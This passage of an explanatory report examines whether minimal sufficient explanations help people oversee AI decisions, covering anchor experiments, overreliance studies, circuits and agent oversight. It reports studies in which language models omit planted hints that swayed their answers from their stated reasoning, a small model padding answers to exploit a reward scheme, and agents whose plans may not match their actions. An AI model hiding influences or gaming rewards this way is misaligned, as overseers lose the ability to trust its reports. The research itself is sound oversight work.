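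In the forward test, students studied 16 examples of the network's output and then predicted its output for new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the output for the same new cases again, so any improvement should come from the explanations. In the counterfactual test, they saw a case and the network's output for it, and predicted the output for an altered version, first without an explanation of the original output and then with one. The students had to answer every time. The researchers made sure the network was wrong as often as it was right, so that nobody could score well by guessing the true answer.

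Anchors improved accuracy by 1.7 percentage points on the review data and 5.0 on the income data. By type of test, the gains were 0.9 points for new cases and 5.7 for altered ones. None of these gains was statistically significant. LIME produced a significant gain of 11 points on the income data, and explanations that pointed to a similar known case produced a significant gain of 9.5 points on altered cases.

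One failure shows a weakness built into sufficient explanations. The network judged "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" to be positive, and the anchor was the single word "bittersweet". The altered version began "A teary film". The anchor could not help with this version because it describes only texts that contain "bittersweet". The students needed a contrastive explanation. LIME and the other methods did no better on this item, and only 7 of 13 answers were right.

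### Why the results differ

Much of the gap comes from the option to say "I don't know". Suppose an anchor applies to a quarter of the test cases and raises people's accuracy on those from 70% to 98%, but leaves it at 70% on the rest. If they can abstain on the rest, they score 98% on the cases they answer. If they must answer everything, their score rises only 7 points, to 77%. Hase and Bansal estimated a similar gain on income data, 5.0 points, with a margin of error of about 8.6 points either way. Their experiment could not have distinguished an effect of this size from no effect, so it is weak evidence that anchors fail.

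Memory may account for some of the rest. Ribeiro and colleagues' participants had one or two rules to apply, while Hase and Bansal's students studied 16 explained examples and could not look back at them during the forward test. Some complained of trouble remembering what they had learned. Hase and Bansal also didn't choose examples whose rules would together cover as many cases as possible, and they acknowledge that anchors might do better with such examples. In Ribeiro and colleagues' simulations with one rearrest model, an average anchor applied to under 5% of cases, but ten well-chosen ones together covered about half.

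The balance between right and wrong verdicts also matters, because when a model is usually right, people can often predict it by working out the true answer, without understanding the model. An overseer most needs to anticipate the cases where this fails, and Hase and Bansal's test gives those cases much more weight.

Participants in both experiments predicted what the model would do but were not asked whether it was right. The experiments therefore measure one of an overseer's jobs, but not the decision to accept or override the model's output.

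### When explanations help people catch errors

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. They compare a useful explanation to a path drawn through a large maze. Finding the path takes a long search, but anyone can check it by following it to see whether it crosses a wall. Similarly, a passage from a reliable source stating that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm lets a person verify an answer about where he was born.

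Most explanations of AI verdicts don't work like that. In one of their examples, an AI wrongly classifies a film review as positive and highlights the praise for the special effects. The praise is real, but the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible. The highlighted words give a believable reason for a wrong answer, and a person would have to read the whole review to catch the mistake. Sometimes an AI instead gives a bad reason for a correct answer, and the person wrongly rejects the answer.

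To support the argument, Fok and Weld sorted 29 published comparisons. In the five where they judged that the explanation let people verify the AI's recommendation, people working with the AI did better than either did alone. In 21 others, they judged that the explanation did not allow verification, and the team did not outperform both. In the remaining three, the team did outperform both, but it also did so when people saw only the AI's recommendations and confidence scores. The pattern is striking, but the results were already public when Fok and Weld decided which explanations counted as verifiable. The explanations were mostly highlighted features and written rationales, and none were sufficient sets.

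*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested the related idea that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. Across five studies, 731 people worked on mazes with four possible exits. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone. Some participants also saw the AI's path through the maze, which went through a wall when the AI was wrong.

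In small and medium mazes, showing the path did not measurably reduce overreliance (how often people accepted a wrong suggestion). In mazes of 50 by 50 squares it did, because following a line was much easier than solving the maze. Written directions such as "left, up, right" were no better than no explanation, since people had to trace them square by square. When the researchers coloured the path blue after it crossed a wall, none of the 15 participants who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents rather than one cent.

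These results are encouraging for explanations in general because they show that overreliance isn't inevitable, but they are less encouraging for minimal sufficient explanations. In the maze, a wrong answer always came with a visibly broken explanation. A minimal sufficient explanation of a wrong verdict has no such flaw. Readers also can't easily check the guarantee itself, because neural networks have no known equivalent of a maze path that a person could trace.

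### The wider evidence

On average, explanations improve people's performance little beyond what an AI's recommendation achieves alone. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined results from 27 articles. People given an AI's recommendation with an explanation did better than people with no help. But in comparisons covering 7,706 participants, adding the explanation improved performance only slightly over the recommendation alone. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true average may be even smaller. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) cites a separate meta-analysis of 370 results, which found that explanations did not significantly improve decisions.

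Haag found no significant difference between types of explanation. This result can't show whether sufficient explanations help, because the analysis has no category for them. Instead, it groups anchors with counterfactual explanations, even though Haag describes the two as logical opposites, since an anchor shows which changes would not change the verdict. Averaging over both could hide a benefit of either.

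Individual experiments vary a lot around that average. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension of radiology reports*, Genc, Ahsen and colleagues (2025) had 4,302 people classify reports as normal or abnormal, and explanations improved their performance. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* covers 34 studies of clinicians, of which 23 reported better diagnoses and four found no change. But some of those gains may have little to do with explanations. In one study, accuracy rose from 82.5% to 88.5% with AI assistance that included explanations, and that comparison alone doesn't show how much of the gain came from the explanations rather than the advice.

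Cau and Spano's loan experiment is more relevant here because it included explanations in the form of rules. They gave 288 people eight loan requests each, with no AI, with an AI's recommendation alone, or with one of four kinds of explanation. Counterfactual explanations stood out because they improved overall accuracy and made people more willing to follow the AI when it was right. These are closer to contrastive explanations than to sufficient ones. People also relied on the AI much more when it displayed high confidence. In Cau and Spano's analysis of two controlled studies, on loans and on screening job candidates, the AI's confidence was again the strongest predictor. A bank that wants better decisions might do well to make the AI's confidence figures accurate before working on explanations.

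Choosing what to show can still help, but minimality may be the wrong basis for the choice. In *Selective Explanations*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked people which words mattered for judging whether a review was positive, and used the answers to decide which parts of the AI's explanation to emphasise. In two experiments with 118 and 161 participants, they found evidence that this reduced reliance on wrong predictions. Some of the benefits seem to have come from letting people give their own input. The selection used human judgements about what was relevant to the task, whereas the deletion algorithm keeps whatever the model's prediction depends on. When a model relies on something irrelevant to the task, an overseer needs to notice that mismatch.

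### How much an explanation could add

Before recruiting anyone, researchers can estimate how much room for improvement there is. Guo and colleagues propose doing this with decision theory. They specify the possible facts (the applicant will or won't finish the degree), the available actions (admit or refuse), and a score for each combination. Then they imagine an ideal decision maker who knows how often each kind of applicant succeeds and always takes the action with the best expected score. Write R(X) for this ideal score when the decision maker sees the application *X*, and R(∅) for the score without seeing it. The potential value is

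R(X) − R(∅)

Suppose 60% of applicants would finish, and an officer's score is the percentage of decisions that are correct. An officer who saw no applications would admit everyone and score 60%. If the best possible use of the applications scores 75%, their potential value is 15 percentage points. An officer who has only the applications, the AI's output and explanations computed from them can't average more than 75%. If the best possible score were 61%, there would be little reason to test explanations on this task.

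An officer may already be using most of the information. Guo and colleagues therefore also calculate how well the ideal decision maker could do from the officers' unaided decisions alone. If that figure were 73% in this example, anything else could add at most two points. If officers know things that aren't in the application, perhaps from an interview, the ceiling has to include that knowledge too. With images or long texts, researchers must also group similar cases before estimating the ceiling, or the ideal decision maker will memorise the data and look perfect.

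The explanation does not improve the ideal decision maker's performance, because software computes it from the application and the AI's output, which that decision maker already has. Explanations can help only because real people miss some of what that information shows. For example, a minimal sufficient explanation of Lisa's admission can direct the officer's attention to her grades and exam pass.

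Guo and colleagues applied the method to two earlier experiments. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Without explanations, their decisions captured only about a fifth of the available value, so there was plenty of room to improve. Highlighting the words that influenced the AI raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, showing similar reviews raised it by 8, and highlighting random words raised it by 7. The margins of error overlap, so much of the benefit may have come from something other than the content of the explanations.

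In the other experiment, people judged whether product reviews were positive. Four kinds of explanation changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 points. The calculation would have predicted this failure, because the explanations added almost no useful information to what people's own decisions already reflected.

The paper presents its method as a correction to Fok and Weld, arguing that an explanation that doesn't let anyone verify the answer can still help people use the rest of their information better. That seems right, but the disagreement is narrower than it looks. Fok and Weld ask when a person and an AI together do better than either alone, and they list the fake-review experiment among those where this didn't happen. People can improve a great deal with an explanation and still do worse than the AI alone.

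### A guarantee about the model

Minimal sufficient explanations do so little to reveal wrong verdicts because they are defined only by what the system would output, not by what the right answer is. Every verdict of a deterministic system has one, because the full list of features is always sufficient and the deletion algorithm can reduce it to a minimal set. So having such an explanation is no evidence that the verdict is correct. Suppose two applicants with good grades and an exam pass are admitted, and one graduates while the other drops out in the first month. {G, E} explains both admissions equally well.

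A defender can reply that the explanation still shows the overseer what rule the system followed, and the rule may be visibly bad. Ribeiro and colleagues' model of rearrests, for example, predicted that a man would be arrested again if he was Black and unmarried, had one to five prior offences, and had committed a crime not against property. They concluded that using the model for bail decisions would be unfair. For a question about a photograph of a dog, the anchor was the single word "What", and the model answered "dog" even when asked "What floor is featured in this picture?" An overseer can object to the first rule without knowing the right answer for a particular prisoner, and the second is plainly absurd.

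This reply is strongest for finding faults and biases. Darwiche and Hirth's theorems give the explanation a definite meaning in that use, since a classifier is biased by their definition if a minimal sufficient explanation contains a protected feature. The auditor also learns something new from the explanation, because the auditor's question is about the system and not the applicant. But the support consists of proofs and of faults that researchers noticed in their own examples. Neither anchors experiment measured whether auditors find more faults with such explanations than without them.

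Guo and colleagues did test a kind of audit, but they used a language model instead of human auditors. It had to judge whether another model's training data included toxic comments. Explanations listing the five most important internal features raised its accuracy by 4 percentage points, while listing only the top one made no difference. These explanations were not sufficient sets either.

Many bad rules look reasonable. One of Ribeiro and colleagues' anchors predicts a bad loan for anyone with a credit score of 649 or less. Whether that is a good rule depends on how many such people repay, which an auditor can't learn from the rule itself. But because the rule defines a precise group, the auditor can pull the records of everyone in it and count how many repaid. If the bank refused all of them, there may be no repayments to count, and the auditor would need data from elsewhere.

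The evidence doesn't support the reply when overseers are accepting or overriding single verdicts. An officer could usefully catch a wrongly entered exam result by checking the premises, but the experiments did not test this. A bad rule is also hardest to recognise in borderline cases. When one income model gave a man a 57% chance of earning more than $50,000, the anchor needed nine of his twelve features. It applied to almost nobody else, and an overseer could learn little from it except that the case was close.

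Experiments give some support for using anchors to predict the system's behaviour, provided that the overseer can abstain on cases the anchors don't cover. These experiments offer no direct evidence for using anchors to tell affected people what decided their case. Arunkumar V's results on benefit refusals suggest that a single true and sufficient reason can mislead applicants about what to change.

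### The experiments that are missing

None of the experiments described here gave people explanations that software had proved to be sufficient and minimal. Anchors come closest, but they allow the model to change its verdict in up to 5% of cases, and the search doesn't guarantee that every condition is necessary. Other direct tests are small. *Minimalistic Explanations* (2019) describes a pilot study that reduced photographs to the regions supporting their labels. The researchers printed these regions on paper and cut them out by hand. *Raising the Stakes* (2025) cites a conference paper titled "Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans".

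Researchers could run a useful experiment with decision trees or other simple models, which allow exact explanations in a fraction of a second. They could give one group a provably minimal sufficient set, another the complete reason, another a contrastive explanation, and another only the recommendation. A fifth group should see randomly chosen true facts about the case, because random highlighting worked well for fake reviews. The AI should be about as accurate as the participants, and its mistakes should come from both wrongly entered facts and bad rules, because a sufficient set might help with only one of these.

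## Applying the checks to language models and agents

Suppose the university replaces its admissions system with a language model that reads the whole application, including the personal statement, and writes a recommendation with reasons. Lisa's old application had four yes-or-no features, so software could check a guarantee against all 16 possible applicants. A 600-word personal statement has no set list of features. Software could treat each word as a feature, but most ways of varying the words outside the explanation would produce gibberish.

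The verdict is also harder to define. Two letters can recommend admission in different words and for different reasons. A model that picks its words partly at random may recommend admission on one run and refusal on the next. If the model works as an agent, using tools and acting on its own, the officer may need an explanation of several hundred actions, each depending on earlier ones.

### Reasons the model writes itself

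Unlike the old system, a language model can supply its own premises. Suppose someone has left a note in Lisa's file saying that the dean would like her admitted. The model recommends admission and writes, "Lisa has good grades and passed the exam. The university admits everyone who has both." Both sentences are true, together they entail the recommendation, and neither is superfluous. But if the note is removed from the file, the same model recommends refusal.

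The two sentences are a sufficient argument for admitting Lisa, but her grades and exam pass are not sufficient for the model's output, because the model refuses the same applicant when the note is missing. Any set of facts that guarantees the output has to include the note. An officer who checks only whether the reasons support the recommendation will miss this.

Researchers test for such omissions by planting a hint. They ask a model a question with and without the hint, select the cases where the hint changed the answer, and check whether the model's stated reasoning mentions the hint. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), the hint is that a Stanford professor favours a particular answer, picked at random from those the model didn't choose without the hint. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) uses a subtler hint, a black square that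 marks the right answers to some easy questions and one option in the real question. When the square changed its answer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet mentioned the square only 3% of the time. Three models trained to reason at length before answering did so 17% to 35% of the time.

More recent models vary widely in how often they acknowledge hints. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) gave six kinds of hints to 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights. Across 498 multiple-choice questions, the hints influenced 10,276 answers. The models' acknowledgment rates for these answers ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. An earlier study had found 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. A model's training mattered more than its size. Models acknowledged hints that appealed to the user's opinion only 53.9% of the time, which is a problem for an officer who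 tells the model what they think of an applicant before asking for its recommendation.

It also matters which text the overseer reads. Young's keyword search found that about 87.5% of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and then suppress it. Keywords are weak evidence for this, because a model can mention a hint just to compare it with an answer it has already reached. The overall rates also varied by up to 12.9 percentage points when the same 10,276 cases were classified in three different ways.

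*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that reasoning can leave out the hint and still be faithful. According to *Thought Branches* (2025), a hint might lead the model to accept a plainly illogical step, or it might add a slight bias that builds up over many sentences. To tell these apart, the researchers restart the model's reasoning from different points and see how the answers change. If the bias is gradual, the written steps may have led to the answer and be faithful in that sense, but the officer would still want to know about the dean's note.

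An officer who suspects the note can delete it and run the model again. This is the same test as changing Lisa's exam result, and it doesn't rely on anything the model writes about itself. But the researchers knew which hint to remove because they had planted it, while an officer with a forty-page file may not know what to delete.

### Whether those reasons help people predict the model

Incomplete reasons might still help an overseer predict what the model will do next. Hong and Roth tested this in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), using yes-or-no questions that require some background knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. Participants saw a question and a model's answer, then predicted the model's answer to a related question, first without the model's explanation and then with it. The researchers wrote the related questions in seven ways,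 such as replacing a key word, adding a relevant fact or reversing an assumption.

Twenty-eight people predicted answers by GPT-4, now an old model. The explanations raised their accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The largest gain, from 76% to 82%, was on questions with an added fact. On questions that reversed an assumption, accuracy rose from 36% to 40%, still below the 50% expected from random guessing.

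Language models in the same role gained far more. Explanations raised a weaker model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and a stronger model's by about 15. Step-by-step reasoning and justifications written after the answer helped about equally. Some of the gain may have come from the models answering more often, since they could decide that they didn't have enough information to predict an answer. The models agreed with the human participants' predictions only about 60% of the time, so their gains are poor evidence of how explanations affect people.

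Participants' notes show when the explanations helped and when they misled. One explanation mentioned a programme that provides free or cheap school lunches to eligible students, and a participant correctly applied this to a question about how many students are guaranteed lunch. Another explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. A participant concluded that the model would call police work dangerous, and changed a correct prediction to a wrong one.

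An anchor includes the condition under which it applies, such as a film review containing "not" and "bad". Prose explanations usually lack such a condition, which may be why people became much more confident with little improvement in accuracy. An overseer in that position could be worse off than one with no explanation.

### Having a language model search for the premises

A language model can also run experiments to find a minimal sufficient explanation of another system's decision. *Procedure without Judgment* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on GlassGate, a set of nine rules that allows or blocks actions by AI agents. Each request has ten features, such as the tool, the destination and whether the data includes login credentials. There are 124,416 possible requests, few enough for software to find every minimal sufficient explanation and grade the model's answer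 exactly.

In one case, an agent tries to email data to a public website. The data includes credentials and personal information, the agent has no authorisation, its declared intent is destructive, and it has two earlier violations. GlassGate blocks the request. The only minimal sufficient explanation for the block is the tool, the destination and the credentials. The destructive intent and the earlier violations don't matter, though someone reading the log might well blame them.

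The language model doesn't see the rules, but it has thirty turns in which it can submit altered requests or ask whether a set of features is sufficient. With these tools alone, Claude Haiku 4.5 found a minimal explanation in 58% of 120 cases and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite in 16%. Their usual mistake was to include one feature too many. Adding one sentence that told them to remove any feature not needed for the guarantee raised these scores to 75% and 43%. Claude Sonnet 5 stayed at about 50%, mainly because it often replied in the wrong format, though the answers it did give were nearly always right.

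The researchers then trained one version of Qwen3-4B, a small model, on 2,000 runs of the deletion algorithm and another on 148 successful searches by larger Claude models. The table shows how often each system's answer was sufficient and how often it was also minimal. All the language models received the extra instruction.

| | GlassGate: minimal | GlassGate: sufficient | New rules: minimal | New rules: sufficient |
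|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion algorithm | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81% | 91% | 100% | 100% |
| Small model, taught by the algorithm | 92% | 98% | 48% | 94% |
| Small model, taught by larger models | 53% | 78% | 50% | 77% |
| Small model, untrained | 0% | 25% | 8% | 85% |

The model taught by the algorithm did very well on GlassGate. On three other sets of rules, nearly all its answers were still sufficient, but only about half were minimal. Arunkumar and colleagues conclude that it had learned a fixed schedule of checks. It made ten checks even when the rules used only three features. Part of its advantage over the other version came from having more examples, but it also did better in all three comparisons with 148 examples each.

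Further training with rewards didn't help the version taught by larger models. The first reward scheme gave too much credit for sufficiency, so the model learned to pad its answers with unnecessary features. A corrected scheme stopped this, but accuracy on new cases barely changed (53% before, 56% after), and a second run with the corrected scheme made another copy of the model much worse.

A company that needed these explanations for its audit log should run the deletion algorithm, which takes ten checks and is always right. A language model might help turn the result into readable sentences. The explanation shows why GlassGate blocked the email, but an auditor would also want to know why the agent tried to send credentials to a public website, which it doesn't show. The agent has no list of rules, and nobody can check its behaviour in every possible situation.

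### Looking inside the network

To explain the agent's own behaviour, researchers can look for a sufficient set of parts in its network. In mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs, such a set is called a circuit. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found a well-known example in GPT-2 small, an early language model. The model usually continues "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

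GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, components that move information between words. To switch a head off, the researchers replaced its output with its average output on similar sentences with other names. This removes information about Mary and John but keeps most other information. The researchers identified a circuit of 26 heads. Some detect that "John" appears twice, others steer attention away from it, and a group called name movers copies the remaining name to the output.

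They judged the circuit by how strongly it favours Mary over John, averaged over many sentences. Write F(M) for the score of the whole model and F(C) for that of the circuit alone. They set three criteria:

- **Faithfulness.** The circuit performs about as well as the model, so F(C) is close to F(M). The circuit reached 87% of the model's score.
- **Completeness.** The two scores stay close when the researchers switch off the same heads in both, whichever of the circuit's heads they choose.
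- **Minimality.** Every head in the circuit makes a difference, at least after some of the others are off.

The need for completeness became clear when the researchers switched off all the name movers at once. They expected the model to fail, but its score fell by only 5% because other heads, which normally don't copy the name, began to copy it. Wang and colleagues call these heads backup name movers and suspect they result from a training technique that switches off parts of the network at random.

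A smaller circuit without the backups was as faithful as the full one, so anyone looking for a short sufficient explanation would have preferred it. But it was clearly less complete, because turning off the name movers left the smaller circuit unable to do the task and barely affected the model's performance.

The backups resemble Lisa's home town, which would have mattered only if she had failed the exam. The deletion algorithm drops either her home town or her exam result, but Wang and colleagues' minimality criterion would keep both, because each matters once the other is removed. Their "minimal" circuit is therefore closer to the list of all relevant features than to a minimal sufficient explanation.

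Leaving backup components out of an explanation matters to anyone who wants to change a model's behaviour. If an auditor finds a minimal circuit through which a model favours applicants from rich towns, and the developers disable it, backup components could preserve the bias. The auditor could not learn about those components from the minimal circuit. Even the 26-head circuit was incomplete. A targeted search found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the model very differently, with a gap of up to 87% of the model's original score.

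The circuit did help the researchers predict mistakes. Since the model detects the repeated name, they added a sentence that repeated "Mary" as well. The model then rated "John" more likely 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the added sentence repeated "John". They concede that someone could have found this weakness without knowing the circuit.

### Circuits with proofs

Wang and colleagues tested their circuit on sample sentences, which can't rule out failures on others. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead use verification software to prove that a circuit stays close to the full network over a whole range of inputs. They also show that "minimal" has several meanings for circuits, using a toy network with two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and six components. The components output

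*x*₂, *x*₁, *x*₁, *x*₁ ⊕ *x*₂, *x*₁ ⊕ *x*₂ and 0

The symbol ⊕ means "exactly one of the two is 1". The network combines all six outputs with ⊕, so identical terms cancel in pairs and the result is *x*₂.

| Kind of minimality | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | At least one component is indispensable | Components 1 to 5 |
| Locally minimal | No single component can go | Components 1, 2 and 3 |
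| Subset-minimal | No group of components can go | Components 2 and 4 |
| Cardinally minimal | No smaller circuit exists | Component 1 |

Components 1, 2 and 3 output *x*₂, *x*₁ and *x*₁. Removing any one of them gives the wrong result, but removing both 2 and 3 leaves *x*₂, which is correct. Testing features one at a time was enough for Lisa because adding a feature can't destroy a guarantee, but the same method fails for circuits because adding a component can break one. Hadad and colleagues proved that testing components one at a time is enough under a stricter test of faithfulness, in which the circuit must match the network for all values in a suitable range that the components outside it could take.

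Experiments on four image tasks compared proven circuits with circuits tested only on samples. When the input changed slightly, the proven circuits' outputs always stayed close to the network's, while only 9.5% to 46.5% of the other circuits' did. The proven circuits were only slightly larger, but each took 3 to 50 minutes to find, compared with less than a second for the others. Current verification software also can't handle the most advanced models.

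### What makes one account of a mechanism better than another

Two explanations of a network can also conflict. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) cites two research teams that published apparently valid explanations of how the same model solves a task, but proposed incompatible mechanisms. To help choose between such explanations, the paper lists explanatory virtues, which are properties that make an explanation more likely to be true.

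Simplicity is one of these, but they distinguish three ways to measure it: the number of things the explanation mentions, the length of its description, and the length of the shortest computer program that could generate it. Minimality concerns only the first, and they point out that a very simple component and a very complicated one count the same.

They also value explanations that are hard to vary, an idea from the physicist David Deutsch. They score an explanation *E* by

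log Acc(*E*) − *k*(*E*)

where Acc(*E*) is the probability it gives to the observed data and *k*(*E*) is its complexity. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit would improve this score. For example, adding a special exception for every wrong prediction would increase accuracy but also complexity.

Other virtues include accounting for many observations together, correctly predicting data that wasn't available when researchers devised the explanation, and appealing to general laws, as Hempel and Oppenheim required. {G, E} does poorly on the first two because it covers so few kinds of applicant. By this standard an auditor should prefer the system's full rule, even though it isn't the shortest explanation of any one decision. Ayonrinde and Jaburi favour compact proofs, which are short proofs of how well a network performs, based on an understanding of its mechanism.

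The number of parts an explanation needs also depends on what counts as a part. Wang and colleagues counted attention heads, but they could have counted smaller units or patterns spread over many heads. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that there may be no single correct way to divide up a network, just as biologists study both cells and whole organisms. The best division depends on the aim, such as controlling the output or detecting deception. A circuit that is minimal under one division may therefore contain superfluous material under another, as the explanation with hexed salt did.

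### What people check when they oversee agents

None of this research shows what overseers of agents look at. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers who used software agents, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. The developers set limits before the agent started, planned the work with it, sometimes watched it, though rarely closely, and reviewed the result. Most never deliberately read the agent's reasoning, and one explained, "I just look at the plan".

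When reviewing results, they used four shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed summaries, code and the agent's stated reasons for signs of trouble.
- They trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject themselves.

Some developers were much stricter with important code. One read and approved every line, because colleagues relied on that developer to know exactly how the code worked. Another had released a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after checking that every line "looked legit". The interviews were held in mid-2025, mostly with people at well-resourced companies who gave agents fairly small tasks. Dhanorkar and colleagues think the small tasks partly explain why so few developers watched the agents work, so habits may differ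 for longer tasks.

A minimal set of premises for each action would probably not help these developers much. They already had more reasoning than they wanted to read, and an agent that takes 300 steps would produce 300 more explanations. A guarantee that the agent would make a certain edit in this situation also doesn't show that the edit is correct. Tests provide some evidence that it is, although they can miss faults. Relying on plans has the same weakness as the argument for admitting Lisa, because a plan can be excellent even if the agent didn't follow it.

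For a single surprising action, a contrastive explanation may be more useful than a sufficient one. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Merhout and Inclezan, 2026) describes a program that gives contrastive explanations for an agent that schedules hospital nurses under twenty policies, with a penalty for each violation. When a user asks why a nurse has a certain shift, the program works out what would have gone wrong if the nurse didn't have it. For example, the night shift might have had only one nurse instead of the required three. A sufficient explanation would have to rule out every alternative schedule, which could involve many other nurses and most of the policies. However, the program relies on explicit rules and penalties, which an agent built on a language model usually lacks.

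Minimal sets could still help software developers if the premises were the agent's changes to the code and the verdict were that all tests pass. Suppose an agent makes 40 changes. Software could undo each one in turn, run the tests, and restore it only if a test fails. This would take 40 test runs and wouldn't require access to the agent's network. It would address a common complaint in the interviews, that agents make unnecessary changes and developers have to review everything again after each correction.

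The resulting set of changes would guarantee only that these tests pass, and it might not be the smallest possible set because changes can depend on one another. Developers shouldn't automatically delete the changes that the tests don't need. One of them might be a security check that no test covers, so those are the changes to read first.
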